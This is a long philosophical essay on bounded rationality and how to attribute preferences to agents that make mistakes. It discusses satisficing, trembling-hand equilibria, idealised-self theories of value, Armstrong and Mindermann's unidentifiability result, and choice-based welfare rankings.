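
Thinking takes time and attention that an agent could have spent on something else. As in Halpern and Pass's model, what she cares about must also determine how much her thinking time is worth.

The choice of u can determine whether a behavior counts as a mistake. In an experiment that Lieder and Griffiths review, participants watched moving dots and judged whether more of them were going left or right, over a long series of self-paced trials. Researchers calculated how much evidence a participant should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. By that measure, people waited too long. If they wanted points, this was a mistake. But if they disliked being wrong more than they liked points, the extra time may have been worthwhile. Lieder and Griffiths offer resource rationality mainly as a method for building models of the mind,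 not as a new standard for judging people. The method starts by stating the problem that the mind is solving, so the researcher has to supply a goal before working out the best heuristic.

### Deciding how to decide

An agent with limited time also has to decide how long to deliberate. When Savage raised the example of the remote digit of π, he asked whether decision theory could take into account the time and effort of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his suspicion that this would "entail paradox", although he could not prove it.

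Thorstad explains the difficulty using the example of a woman deciding how much to save for retirement. Her basic problem, D₀, is to choose an amount. But she could choose it in several ways, such as by following a rule of thumb or building a spreadsheet, so she also faces a problem D₁, which includes the choice of method. She could choose the method carelessly or carefully, which gives a problem D₂, and so on without end. If she has to solve each problem before the one below it, she will never save anything.

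Some economists have tried to define a limit that the series of problems approaches and to identify a rational choice at that limit. Thorstad doubts that such limits are very relevant to the problems finite agents face, because each level takes more thought than the last and soon brings little benefit. A more practical answer is that the person does not have to solve the higher problems herself. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the designer chooses the program and the agent runs it. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already equipped people with good methods for most of their decisions.

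This stops the regress, but it does not show that the methods serve the person's own ends. Natural selection favoured methods that helped our ancestors leave descendants. Someone who wants a quiet life and no children may have inherited methods that are excellent for reproduction but poorly suited to the life she wants. We can describe this mismatch only if we distinguish what she wants from what shaped her methods.

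A good method can produce a mistaken choice, so choices can't be judged entirely by the methods that produced them. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad uses a well-known puzzle to object to judging choices by method alone. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be a good policy, since checking every answer would take too long. But the answer is wrong, and most people withdraw it once someone explains the sum. Thorstad therefore separately judges the answer, the reasoning that led to it and the policy of trusting such reasoning. Someone who bet on 10 cents would lose even if her policy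 was good, and her bet would be a mistake if she wanted to win.

### Good enough

Simon's best-known proposal, satisficing, is harder to fit into this argument because it seems to require almost no preference. An agent that satisfices looks at options one by one and takes the first that is good enough. In Thorstad's example, someone booking a hotel room for a conference wants one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She books the first room that meets all four conditions. She needs to distinguish acceptable rooms from unacceptable ones, but she does not need to rank the acceptable ones.

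The difference is logical as well as practical. Ortega and colleagues note that "this option is good enough" is a statement about one option, whereas "this option is the best" is about every option. An agent can therefore check whether an option is good enough without examining the others, and several parts of the agent could check different options at the same time. In a simulation with a million policies, their satisficing program did not need to examine them all, and its performance depended on the proportion of good policies, not the total number of policies. The program still used a utility function to decide whether a policy was good enough.

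It may be that every satisficer's line has a similar origin. Lieder and Griffiths report a result by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that satisficing is the bounded-optimal strategy for some problems in which information is costly. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the value of a hotel room is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that looking at another room costs 0.02. If the best room so far has value a, the next is better with probability 1 − a, and by (1 − a)/2 on average when it is. The expected gain from looking once more is therefore

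(1 − a) × (1 − a)/2 = (1 − a)²/2

If looking at another room costs 0.02, the agent should take the first room worth at least 0.8, because at that value the expected gain from another look equals its cost. If looking costs 0.08, the threshold falls to 0.6. The agent satisfices, but her threshold depends on how much better one room is than another and on how much she minds searching. A person could follow the rule without knowing where it came from, but it would still be a good rule only because it serves a richer preference.

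The remaining case is an agent who does not use the line as a shortcut. The philosopher Michael Slote imagines a woman selling her house who could get a higher price without risk or delay, but asks for less because she considers it good enough. Slote thinks she may be perfectly rational. Thorstad thinks she is turning down free money, which she could at least give to charity. Each view fits a different kind of seller. If she would be glad of the extra money, for herself or anyone else, she has made a mistake. If she truly does not care about money above her line, it is hard to say what she has lost, unless some reasons apply to her regardless of what she cares about.

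The same two interpretations apply to the hotel guest. Thorstad supposes that she rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely acceptable one for almost $150. If, on reflection, she would swap her room for the one she rejected, then she cares about more than her four conditions, and the conditions were a rough guide to what she wants. If she would not, the conditions express her whole preference. Either way, they come from her own preferences. Another guest might set a limit of $80 or insist on a swimming pool, and no principle of rationality determines which guest is right.

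Satisficing conditions also give no guidance when no option meets them. If every room in town costs more than $150 or is more than five miles away, the guest has to relax a condition. Which one she should relax depends on whether price or distance matters more to her, and the original conditions don't include that comparison. For the same reason, Thorstad denies that satisficing stops the regress of deciding how to decide. An agent still has to set her conditions, choose the order in which to look at options, and revise the conditions when the search goes badly.

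Andreou's book suggests a more general version of the challenge. She thinks that people judge options by categories such as "poor", "good" and "great" as well as by comparing them, and that it can be irrational to end up with an option in a lower category than necessary. Thoma replies that people form these judgements, like their preferences, from attitudes to an option's features, and can get them wrong in the same way. Someone might call a flat "great" and then notice that it is worse in one respect than a flat she called "good", and better in none. If so, categories can be useful summaries of what a person cares about, but they can't be the final standard for her choices.

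Satisficing shows that not every agent needs to rank all its options. An agent could rank acceptable options above unacceptable ones and draw no other distinctions. This is still a preference, though a very coarse one, because the agent is comparing options by its own standard. The preference is incomplete if the agent leaves the acceptable options unranked, and complete if it regards them as equally good.

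### A choice that only a mistake would reach

Game theorists need to know the players' preferences even when they assume the players are rational, because each player has to predict what the others will do. Ortega and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which one agent moves and another responds. The first agent isn't given probabilities for the response, but it may know the other's utility function. If their utility functions are identical, the first agent can expect the response that suits it best, and if they are exactly opposed, it should expect the worst one.

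Suppose that a baker is deciding whether to open a shop in a town where a grocer already sells bread. If she opens, the grocer can share the market or start a price war. The table gives the payoffs for two possible grocers, one of whom prefers sharing and one of whom prefers a war:

| What happens | Baker | Grocer who prefers sharing | Grocer who prefers a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker stays away | 1 | 4 | 4 |
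| Baker opens, grocer shares | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Baker opens, grocer starts a war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the grocer prefers sharing to a war, the baker should open, because she will get 2 instead of 1. If he prefers a war, she should stay away, because opening would leave her with nothing. He would then have to choose between sharing and war only if she opened by mistake, for example by signing the wrong lease. Her decision to stay away therefore depends on a preference that rational play never reveals.

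The economist Reinhard Selten used mistakes to clarify such cases in 1975. Suppose the grocer prefers sharing but plans a price war if the baker opens, and she believes him and stays away. Neither can gain by changing plans alone. The baker would get 0 if she opened, and the grocer gets 4 whatever he plans, because she never opens. The two plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the grocer's threat is empty.

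Selten's remedy was to suppose that each player's hand may tremble, so that every possible move has some small probability of happening by accident. If the baker means to stay away but opens by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the grocer's two plans are worth:

- War if she opens: 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 1 = 3.97
- Share if she opens: 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 2 = 3.98

The grocer does better by planning to share, as long as there is some chance of a mistake, however small. Once he plans to share, the baker should open. Selten accepted only equilibria that are limits of equilibria with such mistakes, or trembles, as their probability shrinks towards zero. The empty threat fails this test, but the same threat passes when it comes from a grocer who really prefers a war.

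In Selten's model, the grocer makes mistakes too, which is a problem for anyone who defines his preference as what he would do if the baker opened. If he makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, a grocer who prefers sharing will occasionally start a price war, and one who prefers a war will occasionally share. The baker can expect 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 from opening against the first and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 against the second. If she opens and a price war follows, she cannot tell from that one move whether the grocer meant it. We can classify the war as a slip or as the intended move only because Selten's model lists the grocer's payoffs separately from what he does.

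## Discovering a preference and changing it

A game theorist can write down the grocer's payoffs before the grocer makes a move. Nobody has written such a list for a human being, and some of Nesov's critics doubted that there was anything to list. In another LessWrong discussion, one of them said that no human has a precise preference. People choose inconsistently, refuse on ethical grounds to pursue their goals in certain ways, and change their minds after new experiences, arguments and social pressure. They also seek out experiences and arguments that are likely to change them. If so, a person's choices can conflict with one another, but there may be no fixed preference that they fail to satisfy.

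### A preference that nobody fully knows

Nesov accepted that people are like this and asked whether that is good. He used "preference" for whatever determines the answer. This does little to answer the critic, who can reply that nothing determines it.

Nesov's comparison with programs is a better reply. The text of the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture already settles whether it will ever halt. If someone publishes a proof of the conjecture tomorrow, we will know more about the program, but the program will be the same. Nesov thought good moral arguments work like this. Someone who hears one may say that she now prefers something else, but only her opinion about what she prefers has changed.

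The comparison with a program shows that a preference could be fixed without being known, so people's uncertainty about what they want is no evidence that they lack a preference. But we know that a program has a text because somebody wrote it, and the comparison gives no similar reason to think that people have a preference.

Wei Dai, whose *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* had started the original exchange, thought that people don't have well-defined preferences, and that arguments can change the preferences they think they have. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct many preferences only when asked about them. Dai thought it made little sense to stop listening to arguments and fill in the vague parts of our preferences with randomness or indifference, though that would be the most direct way to imitate a rational agent. He wasn't sure what we should do instead, but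 expected arguments to be a large part of it.

Another participant objected that an agent with goals has no reason to invite other people to change those goals in unspecified ways. They also pointed out that Dai seemed to assume a standard for preferences that he would recognise when he saw it. This second point supports Nesov, because if Dai can tell a good argument about his values from a bad one, he already has some way of judging them, which Nesov could say is part of Dai's preference.

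Nesov conceded that listening to arguments is risky. People do not take them in rationally, so an argument can shift what they pursue, which is bad as judged by their original preference. But refusing to listen may be worse. An agent that listens may come to clearly understand a preference close to its original one, and, as judged by the original, that can be better than continuing to serve the original without understanding it.

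This is a sensible trade-off, but the agent is in a poor position to make it. If an argument has distorted what she pursues, she will probably judge the result by her new values and think she has learned something.

### The same arguments in two orders

Suppose Ella is deciding whether to leave her savings to her brother or to a malaria charity, and will hear two arguments. Argument X is that a child's suffering matters just as much however far away the child lives. Argument Y is that part of loving someone is not weighing his interests against everyone else's. If she hears X first, she starts from impartiality, dismisses Y as an excuse for favouritism, and chooses the charity. If she hears Y first, she starts from loyalty, decides that X leaves out what matters in a family, and chooses her brother. Neither argument contains a factual error, and she hears both either way.

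If Ella's fixed preference ranks one bequest above the other, Nesov must claim that she reaches the wrong conclusion in one of the two orders. Similarly, in mathematics, what follows from the axioms does not depend on the order in which theorems are proved. If two mathematicians start from the same axioms and contradict each other, either one of them has made a mistake or the axioms are inconsistent. Perhaps Ella made a mistake because hearing X first led her to underrate Y. But her starting attitudes may also have been inconsistent, in which case she could reach both conclusions without making a mistake.

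The comparison with programs can't show whether Ella discovered her preference or changed it. Even if her mind is a program, X followed by Y is a different input from Y followed by X. The program's text determines what she will conclude in each case, but not which conclusion expresses her preference. So besides the claim that her mind determines her responses, Nesov needs some fact about her that makes one of these responses a mistake.

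If arguments change preferences, as Dai thought, Ella need not have made a mistake, whichever order she heard them in. Each bequest is the better one by the preference she ends up with. It would probably seem that way to her, but then it is hard to explain why listening is better than tossing a coin. The order may depend on which friend she happened to meet first, so her choice of heir would be a matter of chance either way. The arguments do leave her with reasons for her choice, but the opposite order would have given her reasons for the opposite choice, and a drug that made her devoted to the charity would also leave her with a preference that the bequest satisfies. Dai could avoid this problem by stressing that he wanted to know what his preferences *should* be, which suggests that there is something to get right. That would bring him closer to Nesov than he appears in their exchange.

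Ella's preference might also be incomplete. It could rule out burning the money while leaving the choice between her brother and the charity open. Nesov can accept this because a fixed preference can have gaps, and Dai can accept it as a description of the vague parts. To find out whether Ella has a gap or has made a mistake, we could tell her that the order of the arguments affected her answer and let her go over both again. If she reached the same answer whichever argument she started with, that would be some evidence that she had been mistaken before. If she did not, that would not prove she has a gap, because she might still settle on one answer after another year of thought.

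### Nesov's two definitions

Nesov tried twice to define preference precisely enough to decide such cases. One attempt was a reply to a question about a religious woman who stops believing in souls and signs up for cryonics, to have her body frozen after death in the hope that someone will revive it. If her preference was about her soul, it is unclear what happens to that preference when she no longer thinks she has one. Nesov proposed that two agents have the same preference if they agree on what should be done, and thought, in each state of knowledge. This definition does not mention the outside world, and it allows a single preference to cover what the woman should do both while she believes in souls and afterwards.

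With this definition, we can tell when two preferences are the same, but not what a preference is. Nesov thought that was enough, because he wanted to copy human preferences into an AI without first having to understand them.

His questioner compared a human with a machine that cares only about making paperclips. Nesov counted everything about a mind as part of its state of knowledge, so a human in the machine's state would be the machine and would make paperclips. This seemed to imply that all agents share one preference. Nesov replied that the human and the machine disagree about what the machine should do in its own state, though he admitted that the technical statement needed work. The questioner then asked how an agent with a crude picture of the world could judge what an agent with an accurate one should do. Nesov answered that programs do not differ in this way, because each works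 only with its own computations. He expected no general method for checking whether two agents' preferences match.

The repaired definition still has trouble with mistakes. Two chess programs that both aim to win will often recommend different moves if one searches further ahead. If we define their preferences by the moves they actually recommend, they have different preferences, and every error becomes a difference in preference. We could instead use the moves they would recommend if they made no mistakes, but then the definition relies on the notion of a mistake, which preference was supposed to explain.

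Nesov's later and more formal proposal avoids this problem by separating the preference from the agent's judgements. He starts with a standard mathematical theory, such as the axioms of arithmetic, and adds two sets of axioms. One set defines A, the action the agent will actually take. The other defines U, the utility that will result, and this second set is the agent's preference. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if A = 1, then U = 1,000". When its time runs out, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility.

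Suppose an agent must open one of ten doors, numbered 0 to 9. According to its axioms, U is 1,000 if it opens the door whose number is the last digit of the smallest prime factor of 1591, and 0 otherwise. At first, the agent can't prove which door makes U 1,000. Once it finds that the smallest prime factor is 37, it can prove "if A = 7, then U = 1,000", and it opens door 7. The calculation changes what the agent does but not its axioms, which is how Nesov thinks a good argument works.

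The agent must not find out what it will do before it decides. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. An agent that had already proved A = 7 could therefore prove "if A = 3, then U = 1,000,000". It would then open door 3, contradicting what it had proved.

Another difficulty is deciding when two preferences are the same. In a related thread, a commenter suggested that a preference should be the function that a program computes, since many programs compute the same function. Nesov disagreed, because he thought that the way the utility is defined matters and its actual value does not. Suppose a second agent has axioms that state outright that door 7 pays 1,000 and the others pay nothing. Both agents would get the same payoff from every door, but if they had to choose quickly, the second would open door 7 and the first might not. It is natural to say that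 they want the same thing and that the second knows better what it wants. To say this, Nesov would have to count different sets of axioms as the same preference whenever they imply the same payoffs. He did allow an agent to replace its axioms with equivalent ones that are easier to use.

The formal proposal makes the idea of a fixed but unknown preference clear for an agent defined by axioms. Ella isn't defined that way, so we can't use the proposal to determine whether she was mistaken.

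### Asking a better-informed self

Many philosophers have tried to derive a person's standard from what she would want if she were better placed to judge. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would make her unhappy, so it seems better to ask what she would want if she knew. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that it is also appealing to think a person's good depends on something in herself, because that helps explain why she would care about it.

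Peter Railton gave a well-known version of this theory in 1986. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises it as the view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The theory relies on what the informed self would want for the actual person because the two may need different things. For example, only the actual Lonnie has a use for a doctor's advice.

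Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), similarly held that we have reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. He also expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in any situation. If he was right, the order in which Ella hears the arguments would no longer matter once she became fully rational.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like, and some experiences are impossible to understand without having them. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how the later ones seem. Someone who has already lived in a great city cannot find out what village life is like for a person who has known nothing else. The same problem arose with Ella's two arguments.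 The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, but would then have verdicts from different points of view and no obvious way to combine them.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises two further objections. The first is that a person may not care what her fully informed adviser wants for her. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel, but if she has none herself, the adviser's empathetic wishes for her may not matter to her. Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. A person can compare two flavours of ice cream without becoming someone else, but normally has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and a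 different sort to appreciate a life of resolute insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no settled character left on which to base a preference.

Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what sort of person to be. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes she had more could therefore care about the empathetic adviser's opinion. This doesn't help with someone who has no such wish. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and notes that her objections don't affect theories that require a person to know only as much as she can know. That is a fair point, and theories based on informed preferences still have defenders, such as Fumagalli (2025), in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. But a theory that limits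 what the adviser knows has to specify which things she knows.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that our attitudes determine what is good should idealise them at all. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by Gwern, quotes Enoch's comparison with a watch. We make sure a watch's battery is charged because we want its reading to match the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the reading determined what time it was, a flat battery would not make the reading wrong.

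Nesov has an answer to Enoch that most idealisers lack. He thinks the preference exists before we reflect, so reflection can track it well or badly, and we have the same reason to improve reflection as to improve any measuring instrument. But this means he cannot define the preference as the outcome of reflection, as he seemed to do when he described it as what one would want on reflection with infinite computational power.

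### Which idealisation?

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) makes the same point with an imaginary robot called Clippy. Clippy's programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a part of its code reserved for its goal. We can read the goal there, so we don't need to imagine a cleverer and better-informed Clippy to find it. If we do imagine one, we can check that its goal is still the same. Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no such place where their goals are written. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are jumbled together, and the idealisation is supposed to produce coherent values from the jumble. If a person's values are defined as whatever the idealisation produces, we can't check whether it has preserved them.

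Different idealisations may then give different answers. Carlsmith supposes that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He may truly value egoism if his idealised self has read the book, and altruism if not. He may think of the book as brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes.

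One might require the idealised self to have full information, which would include the novel. Carlsmith replies that a being who knew everything relevant would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and might want things he could not understand. He would have trouble telling whether the being had discovered what he really valued or had become an alien. Requiring full information also doesn't settle the order in which the being learned things, or how it should resolve conflicts between its desires.

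Letting the person choose her own idealisation does not help much either. She may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value, and if her current views about reflection were final, she could never be mistaken about them. If we ask instead which procedure she would choose once idealised, we need to know which idealised self to ask. Almost any procedure can pass that test, because even if one turned her into a paperclip maximiser, she would probably endorse it afterwards.

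Carlsmith considers a view very close to Nesov's, on which a person is already running a computation that works out her values, and her uncertainty about her values is uncertainty about the output. He grants that there is a fact about what she would do in any fully specified situation. But he thinks it takes substantial interpretation to treat all these responses as steps in one plan, and some of them as noise or mistakes. What she would decide may depend on the weather, her breakfast or the order in which she read some books. If we ask her which of these situations best represents her plan, her answer may also depend on such things.

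The procedures might still converge, and then their differences would not matter. Even if they don't, nearly all of them may agree about some things. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would devote his resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if a person's informed selves recommend different lives, those lives are incomparable for her. This seems the most reasonable thing to say about Ella if her disagreement with herself survives every improvement in her reasoning, because it keeps a standard for many of her choices without inventing a ranking for this one.

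Carlsmith goes further. He thinks that a person has to create some of her values by choosing, and may reject her idealised self even if every way of idealising her gives the same result. If so, Ella's decision could settle what she values when nothing about her had settled it before. This would explain why arguments can matter without revealing a fixed preference. But she could still choose wrongly, since she can fail to do what she has decided on or misjudge how to achieve it.

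Most of the idealised selves that people imagine are also imperfect agents. Carlsmith describes the temptation to keep improving them. If he imagined ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and checking one another's reasoning, he would wonder why he had not imagined a hundred copies or a billion years. Any such group would have limited time and memory, so it would still lose some bets on whether programs halt.

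Gwern uses a similar limit to argue, against Sobel, that we should drop the requirement that an idealised adviser never makes mistakes. By Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, no program can decide in every case whether another program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If we model lives as programs and goodness as a property of what they do, no computable adviser can judge every life correctly. But the same reasoning would count against almost any moral theory. For example, a utilitarian might find a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain program halts, and have no way to work out whether it will.

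That is a good reply to Sobel, but it means we can't define a person's preference as whatever such an adviser would recommend. If the adviser bets that the program will run forever, but it halts and sets off the bomb, the advice was wrong by the standard of the person's own preference.

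## How preferences are attributed to agents that make mistakes

We routinely infer people's preferences from what they do, since we cannot consult their ideal advisers. When a woman runs along a platform and reaches her train just after the doors have closed, we conclude that she wanted to catch it and left home too late. Her behaviour also fits the explanation that she wanted to miss the train and timed her run perfectly, but we do not consider that possibility, so we must be relying on something besides her behaviour.

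### One record of behaviour, many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this problem precise. They explain an agent's behaviour by two hidden things. One is a preference, which gives a number to every action in every situation. The other is a planner, a rule that turns a preference into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, haste and bias. A planner and a preference fit an agent if together they produce everything the agent does. At least three such pairs fit any agent perfectly:

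| Pair | Preference | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for each action the agent in fact takes, 0 for any other | Always takes the action with the highest number |
| Anti-rational | −1 for each action the agent in fact takes, 0 for any other | Always takes the action with the lowest number |
| Indifferent | 0 for every action | Produces the agent's behaviour whatever the preference is |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, and they model the agent as a preference plus a planner that turns the preference into actions. Any preference fits the agent's behavior, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces that behavior anyway. More observation therefore would not help identify the agent's preference.

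The same freedom makes it hard to tell a changed preference from an overridden one. Suppose someone drugs a man and he gives away his savings. Perhaps he is rational throughout, and prefers to keep his savings when sober and to give them away when drugged. Or perhaps he always prefers to keep them, and the drug stops him from acting on that preference. Both accounts correctly predict what he does with and without the drug.

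A machine that acts on someone's behalf cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, there is some preference by which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Such a program needs only a short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the preference, to produce the agent's behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to describe any of the three pairs in the table, so those pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

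The pair most of us would consider sensible is probably more complicated, because it has to describe every human bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated, since a proof would need an exact definition of "sensible". But they do show that any sensible pair is about as simple as its mirror image, which reverses both the preference and the planner. We therefore cannot use simplicity to decide whether the woman on the platform wants to catch trains and is fairly good at it, or wants to miss them and is bad at that.

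The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable. That seems fair, since the inventor would already have to know which pair is sensible.

### Assuming that mistakes are random

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or how rational they are. Observation alone can't supply these. A common one in machine learning is that people choose well but noisily. According to the softmax rule, the chance that an agent takes an option is proportional to exp(λu), where u is the option's utility and λ measures how reliably the agent picks better options. For two options,

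P(first) = exp(λu₁) / (exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂))

Suppose the mountains have a utility of 2 for Ana, the coast has a utility of 1, and λ is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so she chooses the mountains 7.39/10.11, or 73 per cent, of the time. If λ were 0, she would choose each half the time, and if it were 5, she would choose the mountains 99 per cent of the time.

Reversing all the signs, so that the utilities are −2 and −1 and λ is −1, leaves each product λu unchanged, so the rule still predicts that Ana will choose the mountains 73 per cent of the time. With these values, however, she prefers the coast and usually fails to choose it. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that λ is positive, which means that people choose the option they prefer more often than the alternative. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, but the observer cannot infer it from the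 choices alone.

Assuming a positive λ doesn't help with systematic mistakes. Ana misremembered a dull week on the coast as the best of her life, so she chose the coast every time. An observer who used the softmax rule would conclude that she preferred the coast, and would become more confident with each booking.

The rule can also mislead when mistakes are random, because it implies that they depend only on the difference in utility. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, find that mistakes also depend on how hard the options are to compare. Customers can easily see that a phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 a gigabyte beats one at $10.95 a month and $4.45 a gigabyte, because the monthly fees are almost equal. A plan at $32 a month and $1.60 a gigabyte is harder to compare with the second one, because customers have to weigh a higher fee against cheaper data.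 Shubatt and Yang measure ease of comparison by dividing the difference in value between two options by how much they differ feature by feature. In an experiment where the researchers set the value of each option, people made more than four times as many errors in the hardest comparisons as in the easiest.

If a harder comparison reduced Ana's 73 per cent to 62 per cent, an observer who kept λ at 1 would infer that the difference in utility was only half as large. He could correct for this if he knew how often she made mistakes in each kind of comparison, but to count mistakes he needs to know what she prefers. Shubatt and Yang face this difficulty with lotteries, because nobody had fixed what each lottery was worth to each participant. They count a choice as an error if it goes against the preference model that best fits the data. This is a reasonable way to test a theory of errors, but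 it can't provide an independent check on the preferences.

### Assuming that the agent makes sense

Philosophers had encountered the problem decades earlier. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man, Karl, could work out what Karl believes and desires. Lewis later wrote that we should expect radical indeterminacy if we rely only on fit with behaviour. His remedy included a principle of charity, under which we should represent Karl, as far as possible, as believing and desiring what he ought to, given his evidence and training.

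Donald Davidson thought that interpreters must be charitable, because we can't make sense of someone as having beliefs and desires unless we find her largely consistent and largely right. Daniel Dennett applied the idea to machines as well as people. We take what he called the intentional stance towards a chess computer when we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. When the prediction fails, we can look for an explanation in the computer's design.

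Charity easily excludes the three pairs in the table. People have reasons to catch trains, but nobody has a reason to care about performing exactly the movements she will perform. However, the result now depends on the interpreter's own standards, which vary, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented people with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate independence, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Charity about ends is also risky with an unfamiliar agent. If Clippy were new to us, we might look for a sensible purpose behind the paperclips when there is none.

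Preference may still be independent of rationality even if we can find preferences only by presuming that people are reasonable, because this presumption does not require us to attribute the same preferences to everyone. Ana's love of the mountains and Ben's love of home are equally easy to understand, so an interpreter who presumes that both are reasonable can attribute opposite preferences to them. The interpreter must still observe their behaviour to learn which of them prefers what.

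The principle of charity leaves open how much rationality an interpreter must assume. Edward Elliott gives an exact answer for one kind of agent in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017). Standard representation theorems derive an agent's utilities and degrees of belief from her preferences only if those preferences all satisfy their axioms. Elliott's theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. She may choose badly elsewhere, hold incoherent beliefs and overlook what follows from them.

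The basic method goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose Ana chooses sensibly between simple gambles on the mountains and home, which have utilities of 1 and 0 as in her original ranking. Someone offers her a ticket that gives her the mountains if a remote digit of π is a 7, and home otherwise. If she finds this as good as a 10 per cent chance of the mountains, we can infer that her degree of belief in the 7 is 0.1, even though she is not logically omniscient. Once we have measured Ana's utilities with simple gambles, we can use them to identify her mistakes in complicated ones.

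Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that we cannot learn an agent's actual utilities and degrees of belief from representation theorems. One of their reasons is that real people violate the axioms, an objection Elliott partly meets by using weaker conditions. They also point out that these theorems yield unique numbers only if we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, someone who prefers $14 for certain to an even chance of $30 may value each extra dollar less than the last, or she may value every dollar equally but give extra weight to the worse outcome. Different utilities therefore fit the same choice, depending on which rule she follows. Elliott's theorem also needs this assumption, but only for simple gambles, where it is most plausible.

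### Working with choices that conflict

Economists who study welfare often start from choices that contradict one another. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying only on comparisons that an agent's choices never contradict. An agent unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available, regardless of the other options or how the choice is presented.

Dina picked flat A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose she also picks A when all three are available. She never picks B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A ranks above B and B above C. But A and C are unranked, because she picks C when those two are the only options and A when B is also available. The resulting preference is incomplete and not transitive. It can't be circular, because if it were, each flat would rank below another, and she could not pick any of them when all three are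 available.

Under this method, conflicting choices don't establish a preference, but consistent choices do, even if they are mistaken. Ana mistakenly chose the coast every time, so the method counts her as having unambiguously chosen it over the mountains. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst exclude some choices beforehand, such as those made when the agent misunderstood her options. The analyst needs a way to decide which choices to exclude.

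In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) instead produce a complete ranking by finding the one closest to the agent's choices. For each choice, they count the available options that a ranking places above the one the agent picked, and they select the ranking with the lowest total. If every menu has two options, the total is the number of choices that the ranking contradicts.

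Suppose that Dina visits flats in pairs over several months, and picks A over B 60 times, B over C 30 times and C over A 10 times. The six possible rankings then compare as follows:

| Ranking | Choices it reverses |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 |
| A, C, B | 40 |
| B, C, A | 60 |
| B, A, C | 70 |
| C, B, A | 90 |

The best ranking is A, B, C, which treats her ten choices of C over A as mistakes. The other two rankings that reverse only one comparison would treat 30 and 60 choices as mistakes.

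*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* contrasts this method with an older one by Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks, which finds the largest set of choices that a single ranking can explain. The two methods agree when every choice is between two options. When there are more options, the older method counts every mistake equally, whereas Apesteguia and Ballester count picking the worst of three flats as twice as bad as picking the second best.

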